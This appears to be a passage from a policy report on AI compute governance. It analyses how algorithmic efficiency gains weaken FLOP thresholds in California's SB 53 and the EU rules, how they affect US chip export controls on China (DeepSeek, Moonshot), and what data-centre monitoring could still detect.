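Lowering a threshold tenfold extends its coverage of any model by 2.1 years if algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, or by 1.3 years if it improves 6× a year. After that, the legislature has to lower the threshold again. A single tenfold jump in efficiency cancels that extension.

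These periods are short compared with the time it takes to change a law. California's first report on its thresholds is due in 2027. If the legislature acted on it that same year, an ordinary bill would take effect in January 2028. Even at the slowest rate in the table, a model that took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train at the start of 2027 would by then take only 10^26, which is the threshold. The Commission could move faster, but if it took six months to adopt a delegated act, efficiency would still improve by a factor of 1.7 at 3× per year and 7.7 at 60×.

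A legislature could allow for its own slowness by setting the number low from the start. If a revision takes L years and the legislature also wants protection against a sudden s-fold jump, the threshold has to satisfy:

T ≤ C0 ÷ (s × g^L)

For a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, with a one-year delay, sixfold yearly progress and one tenfold jump, T is about 1.7 × 10^24. At the early-2024 prices used above, a run of that size costs about $9 million. A threshold low enough to still cover the capability after a sudden efficiency gain would therefore apply to many companies.

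The formula applies to a developer using the best current methods. Others may need years to learn them, and a method that works at 10^26 FLOP may do less for a smaller run. The formula also assumes a fixed level of capability, but a leading developer can use the savings to train a bigger model and stay above the threshold. When legislators first chose 10^26, it was reasonable to expect leading developers to do this. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that each main GPT release had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and that on this trend GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pretraining alone. OpenAI broke the trend in 2025, after its big pretrained model of that February, GPT-4.5, proved a disappointment.

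### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

On 4 December 2026, two co-founders of Anthropic gave a figure for the compute used in the company's training runs, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan did so in the article that also contained the company's loss curve, and Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, did so on X. McCandlish wrote that outsiders tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and that many had used far less.

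According to the forum post by backslashN, McCandlish also clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. SB 53 counts those stages too, so if the figure had covered pretraining alone, the models might still have exceeded the legal threshold.

Kaplan also predicted that, as AI makes research more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one training run, even if it did not limit the pace of its research. Compute would remain perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, but it would no longer show up in the total for one run.

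A developer could plausibly use an enormous amount of compute while each of its models stays below the threshold. At early-2024 prices, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about 5 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

Anthropic gave no FLOP figure for any model and did not say which ones exceeded 10^26. "Most" is a weak claim, because the company's 2026 releases include small, cheap models such as Claude Haiku 5.5. Forum user Vladimir Nesov, who made this point, thinks the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. If so, the models below the threshold would include several versions of Opus, Anthropic's next tier down.

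Nesov also considered the case in which Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. He guesses that methods available later in 2026 are about three times as efficient. Anyone with those methods could then train an equally good model with 10^26 FLOP, which is exactly the legal threshold, and SB 53 applies only above it. These are an informed outsider's guesses, but they show how small the margin is even under assumptions that favor the threshold.

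The statement also covered only models that Anthropic has released. The company's charts include three internal models from August, September and November 2026. The newest scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the strongest public model. It is still unknown how much compute was used for these internal models.

### Which duties depend on the figure

A developer whose models take less than 10^26 FLOP to train escapes much of SB 53, though not all regulation. The law requires a transparency report for each new frontier model, which it defines as a model above that threshold. Anthropic could therefore release a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP without publishing a report on it, even if it were the most capable model in the world. Large developers must also send California their assessments of catastrophic risk from using frontier models internally.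 This duty doesn't cover models below the threshold either, although the strongest models are often unreleased.

Other duties apply to the company. A developer that has trained even one model above the threshold is a frontier developer, and if its revenue exceeds $500 million, it must maintain a published safety framework. Employees responsible for assessing safety risks have legal protection if they report a serious danger. These provisions would still apply to Anthropic if just one of its models were above the 10^26 threshold. They would not apply to a company that never crossed it, which is the situation Kaplan's prediction describes.

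Incident reporting also depends on the figure. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced that they were dealing with a security incident during the evaluation of an OpenAI model. The California Assembly cited the announcement in a background paper for a cybersecurity hearing. Whether a company must report such an incident to the state depends on what happened, how much harm it did, and how many FLOP were used to train the model. But an attack on an outside company does the same damage whether the attacking model was trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP or 2 × 10^26.

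The disclosure changes less in Europe. A model between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP is still above the EU threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. Developers of general-purpose models must also document them, publish a summary of the training data and respect copyright, even below 10^25. Because Anthropic sells its models in Europe, it must assess the risks of many models that SB 53 misses, but the results go to the Commission, and California has no right to see them.

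The EU threshold also has gaps. Assuming the chips ran at 30 percent of their peak speed, the chip-hours in the previous section work out to about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B and about 3 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3. The two models perform about equally well, but only Llama is above the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment points to a similar gap in SB 53, which does not cover DeepSeek's models even though US government tests found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than comparable American ones.

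### Should the line move to 10^25?

机器之心 reports that Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. The December disclosure is the best evidence for its case, because if some of the world's most capable models take less than 10^26 FLOP to train, a law meant for frontier developers needs a lower threshold. A 10^25 threshold would also match the European one, so a company with customers on both continents would have the same models covered in each.

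David Sacks, who advised the Trump administration on AI, attacked the proposed 10^25 FLOP threshold on 30 November, four days before the disclosure. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* gives his argument. The leading models take around 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times more than the threshold, so rules for advanced systems would apply to developers of much weaker ones. Complying costs roughly the same for a small company as for a large one, so well-funded laboratories can afford it and may even gain if their smaller rivals cannot.

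The disclosure weakens the first half of this argument. The figure of 10^27 FLOP may be right for the largest models, but if many leading Claude models were trained with less than 10^26, a threshold of 10^25 is within a factor of ten of them. The point about costs is stronger. A run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $52 million in early 2024, and if chip rental prices have followed the long-run trend in chip prices, it costs perhaps $20 to $25 million now. An independent programmer could not come close to affording that, but a well-funded start-up could.

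The effect of a compute threshold depends largely on what else the law requires. Anthropic's proposal concerns large developers. If Congress copied California's revenue test of $500 million, a start-up below that level could train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and have no duties under the strictest tier. Sacks's objection would then apply mainly to the lighter duties, such as publishing a short report. But the strictest tier would also exempt a small company that used an efficient method to build a model that might be as dangerous as a large company's.

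A compute threshold also needs a rule for fine-tuning. Thousands of small firms adapt published models with a little extra training. If the law added the original developer's compute to theirs, a firm that spent a few hundred dollars could exceed 10^25 operations. California avoids this by counting people as frontier developers only if they used enough compute themselves to meet the state's threshold. A federal law with a lower threshold would need the same protection more urgently, because more of the published models that people adapt would exceed it.

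### Why a lower line catches more harmless models

Smaller training runs are more common than larger ones, so each time the threshold is lowered, it covers more additional models than the last time, and a smaller share of those additional models are dangerous. Suppose, hypothetically, that developers release 5 models above 10^26 FLOP in a year, all of them capable of serious harm. They release another 40 between 10^25 and 10^26, of which 8 are dangerous, and 300 between 10^24 and 10^25, of which 3 are.

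| Threshold | Models covered | Harmless models covered | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 5 | 0 | 11 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 | 32 | 3 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 345 | 329 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 means examining five more models for each additional dangerous one found, and lowering it again to 10^24 means examining a hundred more for each. Nobody knows the true numbers, and the case for 10^25 depends on a judgement that they are roughly those in the second row.

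Algorithmic progress also makes a compute threshold worse at sorting models by ability, because developers adopt new methods at different times and models with the same FLOP count can therefore differ widely. A developer who rebuilt GPT-4 today with the methods of 2023 would exceed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP with a model that no longer causes concern, while a developer with the latest methods could build a much stronger model below the threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to cover the stronger model would still leave the weaker one covered.

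Some large training runs are mostly harmless for reasons unrelated to efficiency. A developer might use 10^25 FLOP to train a video generator, which can produce convincing fakes but can't plan a cyberattack or explain how to culture a virus. Legislators can write definitions that exclude some of these models, as California does by covering only general-purpose ones.

### Is the threshold worth keeping?

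Some critics would abandon compute thresholds altogether. The policy analyst Dean Ball argued for this in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He begins with the political scientist James C. Scott's idea that states impose simple measures on a complicated world so that they can administer it, which is why FLOP counts appealed to governments. Ball thinks they are a bad choice because compute is a cost that AI developers are already trying to reduce, and a threshold gives them one more reason to do so. American law also regulates large banks more strictly than small ones, but few banks will shrink to avoid the rules because they want to grow.

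This extra incentive is probably small. A developer that cuts the compute for a $520 million run by nine tenths saves about $470 million, which is reason enough to do it without a law. A threshold could still affect a company whose planned run is only slightly above it, since a small cut in compute would remove a legal duty. But Ball's underlying point is correct, because ordinary commercial pressure moves capable models below any fixed threshold even if no one is trying to avoid regulation.

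Ball notes that Cohere had by then released an open model that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about one eighteenth as many parameters. He also cites Sakana AI, a Japanese company that had merged existing open models into a new one that scored better than any of its parent models. Merging takes very little compute because it involves no training from scratch. Regulators would have to decide whether to count the compute of all the parent models, only the largest one, or none of them toward the new model's total.

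Ball then describes two ways a threshold could develop. Governments might raise it as the largest runs grow. It would then apply only to the biggest companies, which he says already test their models seriously, while smaller ones would soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. Or governments might leave it at 10^26. As chips became cheaper, a growing share of the industry would exceed the threshold, and the burden would become heavy for a technology that had so far done little obvious harm.

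Ball did not consider lowering the threshold, which Anthropic now proposes. His forecast that a fixed threshold would cover much of the industry looks doubtful after the disclosure, because efficiency gains have let leading models fall below 10^26 even as chips improved. He was right that smaller developers would catch up with less compute. He proposed applying existing law to AI and developing technical standards for testing, while keeping reporting requirements for the largest runs to give policymakers some peace of mind.

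The total also leaves out what a developer adds after training, such as tools or longer reasoning. It can also miss compute used in distillation. If a company spends 5 × 10^26 FLOP on a large model and then uses its outputs to train a small one with 10^25 FLOP, much of the small model's ability comes from compute that a regulator might never count. The EU rules include the compute used to generate synthetic data, but California's definition does not mention it, so the same model can have two different legal totals.

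Heim and Koessler defend the threshold as only a first filter before closer tests. This is a good answer to Sacks and to the complaint about harmless models. If crossing the threshold first leads to a notification and a set of standard tests, a false alarm takes some of a developer's staff time, and the regulator can then exempt the model from further duties. The defence is a much weaker answer to the December disclosure, because efficiency gains cause the filter to miss models, and later tests can't correct a miss when nobody tests the models below the threshold. The filter argument therefore supports a low threshold with light initial duties, but gives little support to one that stays at 10^26.

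This is also a reason to let an agency change the threshold. A government that can lower the number within months can start with a higher one and cover fewer harmless models, whereas a legislature that needs a year or more has to start with a much lower one. By this standard the EU arrangement is better than California's, although the Commission could still be too slow to respond to a jump like those described in the previous section.

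American legislators have reason to be cautious about lowering the threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. Seemingly minor disagreements over definitions and scope have often blocked legislation. SB 53 passed only after its sponsor narrowed it, partly by dropping a requirement for independent audits.

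California may now make its 10^26 FLOP threshold less important. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which the Governor published in November 2026, sets out recommendations for mandatory standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training and deployment. Under the recommendations, the state could also order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. If these powers extended to every developer, they would cover a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold, but the state would need another way to decide which of many thousands of models to examine first. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will start work on the recommendations with the legislature in January 2027, when the first official review of the threshold is also due.

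## Do chip export controls still work when training gets cheaper?

Export controls can preserve a lead in AI when training gets cheaper, because the country with more chips can use the better algorithms too. But they cannot keep a rival below a fixed level of capability for long. American officials have cited both aims to justify the controls. Evidence from China suggests the controls do little to prevent any single training run, but limit how many experiments Chinese developers can run and how many users they can serve.

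### What the United States restricts

The American rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Since October 2023, a company has needed a licence to sell China a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and officials normally refused to grant one.

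In January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed this policy for some chips. Under its new rule (Federal Register, 2026), officials decide case by case whether to allow sales of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 but has more and faster memory, meets both limits. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not qualify. The seller must show that the sale won't delay orders from American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips. China may receive at most half as many units of a given chip as American customers do.

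Few chips have shipped under these terms. In July a Commerce Department official said that only a very small quantity had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By August China had approved the first deliveries. Each buyer's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth in its latest quarter and then stopped shipping (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

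Chinese companies have also rented restricted chips in other countries. A rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), aims to stop this. Since 19 November 2026, it has required suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies remote use of a "significant" amount of compute. Data centres that already did so have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social networks use to recommend products and posts. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion, though American companies there are largely exempt.

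"Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, at one data centre or across several that share work over a network, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 H100s reach that figure. Running at 30 percent of peak speed for 90 days, they would perform 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a fifth of the EU threshold.

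The remote-access rule is therefore a kind of compute threshold, and better algorithms weaken it in the same way. A developer with 760 H100s would need about five months to train DeepSeek-V3. After a threefold gain in efficiency, training an equally good model would take seven weeks, and the data centre still wouldn't need a licence. A developer could also rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites and use them for separate experiments, though it couldn't easily combine them for one large run without linking the sites.

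### Who gains when training gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a developer who spends the same amount as before gets a better model. Their paper expresses a model's performance p as

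p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h converts money into FLOP, and f_a converts FLOP into performance. Cheaper chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. Export controls affect only f_h, because they make each FLOP more expensive for the rival or impossible to buy. An efficiency shock is a jump in f_a, which chip controls cannot directly prevent from reaching a rival.

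Suppose a leading country can use 10^26 FLOP for a training run and its rival can use 10^25. Researchers then find a method that makes training ten times as efficient. The table gives each side's effective compute, with efficiency set at 1 before the discovery.

| Situation | Leader | Rival | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10× |
| Both use the new method | 10^27 | 10^26 | 10× |
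| Only the leader has it | 10^27 | 10^25 | 100× |
| Only the rival has it | 10^26 | 10^26 | None |
| Both use it, but compute above 2 × 10^26 adds nothing | 2 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 2× |

If both sides use the new method, the leader keeps its tenfold advantage. But the rival can now match the leader's previous best model, and any further gain would let it build a better one. Export controls can therefore still preserve a relative lead, but they no longer deny the rival capabilities that used to take 10^26 FLOP or less.

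The Commerce Department gives two aims for its chip export controls. It wrote the conditions of the January rule partly to keep China's advanced computing from exceeding America's. It defends the November rule by pointing to models that could help an adversary develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, and a lead over that adversary isn't enough to prevent this.

### How much time a lead in chips buys

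Even if the ratio of the leader's chips to a rival's stays constant, the leader's head start is shorter when algorithms improve faster. Suppose the leader has R times the rival's compute, and algorithms become g times as efficient each year. A rival with the same methods and a fixed stock of chips reaches the leader's present capability after ln(R) ÷ ln(g) years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Delay from a threefold lead in chips | Delay from a tenfold lead in chips |
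|---|---|---|
| 3× | 12 months | 25 months |
| 6× | 7 months | 15 months |
| 60× | 3 months | 7 months |

A rival that keeps buying chips would catch up sooner. Pilz and his co-authors recommend that governments use the delay to prepare defences. Faster algorithms would leave them less time, even though the leader would be as far ahead in effective compute as before. A sudden tenfold gain would remove the whole delay in the last column.

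A threefold lead is close to the one Barath Harithas projected in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, which estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million. The gap in compute was wider because American chips were better, though the Chinese figure left out smuggled chips. Harithas thinks national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one laboratory to match the best American laboratories.

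An efficiency gain also makes every chip that a rival already owns more useful. Officials can lower a compute threshold after a shock, but they can't recall chips they have allowed a rival to buy. Harithas counts about 790,000 A800s and H800s, which Nvidia made for China and sold there until the United States banned them in October 2023. If all of them were A800s, the slower of the two and about as fast as the A100, about 137,000 of them running at 30 percent of peak speed could perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

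No Chinese developer could easily take over a sixth of those chips, because several companies own them and many are already in use for other work. The government might be able to pool them, and Harithas expects it to try. So the controls have probably not denied China the hardware for a frontier-sized training run. It is less clear whether its developers know how to use that hardware as efficiently as Anthropic does.

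### When the leader's advantage shrinks

The leader keeps its full advantage only if new methods reach both sides. Pilz and his co-authors note that large developers can afford the best researchers and have become more secretive. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Secret methods then spread through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change companies. Secrecy usually helps the leader, which has more chips for experiments and so is likely to discover more. But according to the table, a single breakthrough that a rival finds first and keeps secret could cancel a tenfold advantage in chips.

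Export controls also depend on extra compute remaining useful. Software could already read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a developer with a thousand times more chips would gain almost nothing on that task today. When a leader approaches a ceiling on performance like this, each efficiency gain helps its rivals catch up. General-purpose AI has no obvious ceiling yet, but particular dangerous tasks might. If a model already gives correct instructions for making a toxin, a rival has little need for a better one. Pilz and his co-authors add that even a very capable protein-prediction model might fail to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

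Even when the ratio of compute between two sides stays constant, the difference in quality between their models can shrink long before either reaches a ceiling. Suppose the part of a model's loss that training can remove is a × C^(−α), where C is effective compute. If both sides' effective compute grows tenfold, this part of the loss falls by a factor of 10^α for each, and so does the difference between them. With α = 0.05, the difference shrinks by only about 11 percent, and abilities can improve abruptly when loss improves only a little. Even a small difference can be worth a great deal in a contest where the better model wins outright, such as high-speed trading.

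### What DeepSeek showed

In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, a model roughly as good as GPT-4, for $5.6 million. That figure estimates the cost of renting chips for the final training run, which used 2.788 million chip-hours, at about $2 per hour. It is not what the company spent on hardware, and DeepSeek acknowledged in its technical report that the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. At the early-2024 rental price of $5.60 an hour, the same run would have cost almost $16 million, still far below the roughly $100 million for GPT-4.

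DeepSeek followed V3 with R1, a reasoning model that cost users a small fraction of what OpenAI charged for its equivalent, o1. Nvidia's shares fell sharply in January 2025. Some commentators concluded that the export controls had backfired and that the United States should lift them. If a Chinese company could match American models with so little compute, they saw no point in denying it more.

Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim defended the controls in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). Heim also co-wrote the paper on access and performance effects, so his defence draws on the same model. They pointed out that DeepSeek had acquired 10,000 A100s before the United States restricted them. Running at 30 percent of peak speed, that cluster alone could have performed all the operations in V3's training run in about five weeks.

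DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which it could buy because of a mistake in the October 2022 export rules. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with those rules, but the chip calculated as fast as the banned H100. According to Lin and Heim, the Commerce Department realised this within a month but took until October 2023 to ban the H800. They argue that better rules would have forced DeepSeek to use the H20, which has 6.7 times less computing performance than the H100.

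That would have made the run harder. Training V3 on H20s would have taken about 18.7 million chip-hours, or 8,600 chips running for 90 days instead of 1,300 H800s. Harithas projected that China would receive 1.9 million H20s and similar chips in 2024 and 2025. The mistake with the H800 made V3 cheaper and easier to train, but a well-funded Chinese company could probably have trained it anyway.

Lin and Heim also say that V3 fits the normal trend in efficiency. A comparison with GPT-4 supports them. V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, nearly seven times less than the estimate for GPT-4, and came out 21 months later. If efficiency triples every year, it would improve about sevenfold in that time. V3 also did better than the original GPT-4 on many tests, so it was probably somewhat ahead of the trend.

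The trend doesn't explain the elevenfold difference between V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released only five months earlier. Even at sixfold progress a year, five months would bring only about a twofold gain. Meta chose a conventional design while V3 used mixture of experts, so some of the gap reflects Meta's caution. DeepSeek's engineers still deserve credit for making an efficient design work on a large scale.

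The episode is poor evidence that controls can't work, because DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that the rules had failed to restrict. But it shows how slowly officials corrected a known mistake. They also took about five months to restrict exports of high-bandwidth memory after news of the plan leaked in July 2024, and Chinese companies used the delay to build up stocks. The Commerce Department can legally move much faster. It released the remote-access rule only days before the rule took effect, and it didn't have to consult the public first. But if officials need eleven months to notice and fix a problem, efficiency could improve 2.7× in that time at a rate of 3× per year, or 5.2× at a rate of 6× per year.

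### Chinese developers in 2026

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, provides the best recent evidence of what Chinese developers still need. Its Kimi K3 model impressed Silicon Valley in July 2026. Within days Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company of breaking American export rules. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), he said Moonshot had acquired servers with Blackwell chips and used others in Thailand. He also accused it of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build K3. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment.

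If Kratsios is right, Kimi K3 shows that the controls leaked, but it provides little evidence of how good a model Moonshot could have built without restricted chips. The company's plans are more informative. Chen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* that it wanted more Blackwell chips for Kimi K4, a much larger successor. Moonshot had become good at building competitive models cheaply but, if the reports are accurate, still took legal and political risks to get more compute. In terms of the two effects, it was using its better methods to build a stronger model rather than to save on chips.

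The remote-access rule affected Moonshot almost immediately. The company abandoned a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At the late-November rental price of $7.19 an hour for the B300, one of the Blackwell chips, $150 million would buy about 21 million chip-hours. DeepSeek reported using less than a seventh as many chip-hours to train V3, on slower chips.

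Moonshot now expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas compute, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each release takes a fixed amount of compute, doubling the interval implies a loss of about half Moonshot's supply. Better algorithms would make up for that loss in about eight months if efficiency grows 3× per year, or five months at 6×. Moonshot would then release models of a given quality at its old pace, but American developers would have used the same months to improve their own models.

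This forecast comes from unnamed sources and concerns a rule that had been in force for a week. Data centres that already served Chinese customers still had until February 2027 to obtain licences, and the Commerce Department could grant them. Moonshot might also find other suppliers. According to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026), Bloomberg reported in November that Moonshot had agreed to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips inside China, though Moonshot disputes the documents. Such servers usually hold eight chips each, so the deal would have covered only about 256 chips.

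Black-market prices suggest that smuggling can't easily fill the gap. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that a rack of B300s sold there for $2.8 million after a steep price rise. Buyers wouldn't pay so much if better algorithms had made the chips unnecessary.

Z.AI, another leading Chinese developer, is a less clear case. It had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. One of the sources in The Business Times blamed the delay partly on OpenAI and Anthropic getting better at preventing distillation. The new chip restrictions could push the release into 2027. A slowdown in China is therefore weak evidence that chip controls alone are working, since American companies got better at protecting their models at about the same time.

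Distillation also produces the access effect, because a developer who trains on a stronger model's answers benefits from compute that someone else paid for. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of doing this, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Distillation helps a follower stay close behind, but a developer who mainly copies the leader will struggle to overtake it. Like a general efficiency gain, it weakens controls meant to deny a capability more than controls meant to preserve a lead.

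### What chips are worth after training gets cheap

A developer needs chips for experiments as well as for the final training run. Sanderson and colleagues quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on advanced chips were. His remark is consistent with DeepSeek's reputation for needing few chips, because the $5.6 million figure for training V3 did not include the experiments that made the model efficient.

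Tadepalli's formula for Anthropic, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to research compute^0.45, gives a sense of how much those experiments might matter. A rival with equally good researchers and a tenth of the research compute would progress at 0.1^0.45, or about 35 percent, of the leader's pace. If the leader's efficiency grew sixfold in a year, the rival's would grow about 1.9-fold, and the leader's advantage in effective compute would grow from 10× to about 32×.

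This calculation assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader, which underestimates China. Its developers read published research, study American models and hire people with experience abroad. If they learned everything immediately, the leader's advantage would stay at 10×. The true advantage is probably between 10× and the calculated figure, depending on how well American companies keep their secrets. Chip controls and secrecy therefore support each other, because having fewer chips slows a rival's own discoveries and secrecy stops it from copying the leader's.

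Research compute could become even more valuable if AI systems do much of the research, because chips would then run the researchers as well as the experiments. Pilz and his co-authors suggested in 2023 that leading developers might use capable models as automated workers to further improve their own efficiency. A country with a tenth of the chips would then have fewer automated researchers as well as fewer experiments, and the 35 percent figure would be too high.

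Inference also takes large numbers of chips, and cheaper training doesn't necessarily reduce that need. Moonshot sought Nvidia chips in European data centres mainly for inference, though it also asked about clusters for training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. A company that can't serve its users loses revenue it could have spent on research. Reasoning models increase the need for inference chips because they use more compute for each answer. Lin and Heim add that developers run existing models to generate training data for the next ones, so a shortage of inference chips can slow training too.

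Some efficiency gains help with both training and running models. Z.AI released GLM-5.4 in November 2026 with 750 billion parameters and said a new design let the model match others with two to three trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, storing its weights takes six H200s, compared with 15 to 22 for the larger models. If the company is right, it can run two or three times as many copies on the same hardware. American developers could do the same once they worked out the design, and they have more hardware.

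An advantage in inference protects against some threats better than others. A country with ten times as many chips as an attacker can run ten times as many copies of a model to look for flaws in its own software before the attacker finds them. Pilz and his co-authors think this could help defenders even when the attacker's model is equally good. The advantage helps much less against a biological weapon, because the defender still has to develop, test and distribute a treatment.

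### Does scarcity make developers more efficient?

Some critics believe the controls defeat themselves by forcing Chinese companies to invent better algorithms. Harithas considers developing such algorithms a plausible strategy for China. He argues that today's models use so much compute partly because researchers designed them around the chips they had, and that China has a strong incentive to look for methods that would make American controls less relevant.

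Lin and Heim reject the claim that chip scarcity produces better innovation overall. They write that American companies also try to get more from each chip, and that developers with fewer chips can test fewer ideas. They add that if scarcity helped, start-ups with little compute would lead the field instead of companies that have invested more than $500 million in AI chips. That last argument is weaker than it appears, because most start-ups also lack money, data and experienced staff, while DeepSeek had all three and was short mainly of chips.

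Scarcity is more likely to change what researchers work on. A team with few chips will put more effort into saving compute, while a team with many may find it quicker to train a bigger model. The team with few chips makes fewer discoveries in total, but more of them may weaken compute-based rules. No one has measured the size of this effect. V3 is consistent with such an effect, but it could also have a simpler explanation, which is that DeepSeek had very good engineers.

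Even if a shortage of chips did lead to V3, American companies with far more chips could use the results, because DeepSeek published its methods and released the model. A discovery shared this way leaves the American lead intact but spreads the capability to everyone else, including groups that neither government controls. The lead would be in danger if Chinese developers began to keep such discoveries secret, and they have more reason to do so as the rivalry intensifies.

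Scarcity also gives China a reason to make better chips. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) reports that experts expect the latest restrictions to slow Chinese developers in the short term but strengthen Beijing's efforts to replace Nvidia. In early 2025, Lin and Heim thought Huawei was falling further behind, because its 2022 chip was only 1.2 times as fast as the previous version while leading firms were tripling performance with each generation. With better algorithms, Huawei's chips wouldn't need to be as fast. If training became ten times as efficient, a cluster of Chinese-made chips one fifth as fast as Nvidia's could do twice the work that the same number of Nvidia chips did before, and US export controls couldn't block the supply.

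## What can data-centre monitoring still see when a frontier run fits on fewer chips?

After a large efficiency gain, governments could still find the biggest data centres and check what the chips there were doing. They would have much more trouble finding the smaller sites that had become big enough for a frontier run. Satellite images reliably reveal data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more. A year-long run of 10^26 FLOP already fits on fewer chips than that, and after a 500-fold gain in efficiency, 16 chips could produce the same capability in the same time.

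### What monitoring would consist of

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks. In the first two, which resemble the scheme Scher and Thiergart outlined, verifiers confirm that a state has declared all its large data centres and that the declared work accounts for all the chip time. In the other two, they confirm that developers trained each model with the data, code and compute they reported, and that any safety test results are correct. Baker and colleagues designed these checks for activities that use thousands of chips for several months, and deliberately excluded smaller ones.

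| Method | What verifiers would learn | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and cloud billing records | Who owns or rents chips | Exist, but no international register combines them |
| Satellite images and electricity records | Where large data centres are | In use |
| Declarations and inspections | Whether a site holds the chips its owner reports | Routine for nuclear sites, not yet for AI |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Whether anyone knows of an undeclared site or run | Could start soon |
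| Chips that report their location | Roughly where each chip is | Early development |
| Network taps and power sensors at data centres | Whether chips did the declared work | Needs research and testing |
| Tamper-resistant counters on chips | How many operations each chip performed | No working prototype |

A chip register would list every AI chip with its owner and location. Epoch AI has already traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). It has matched just 15 percent of the chips to a particular building, though it looked only for very large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million chips whose owners Epoch AI has not traced, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

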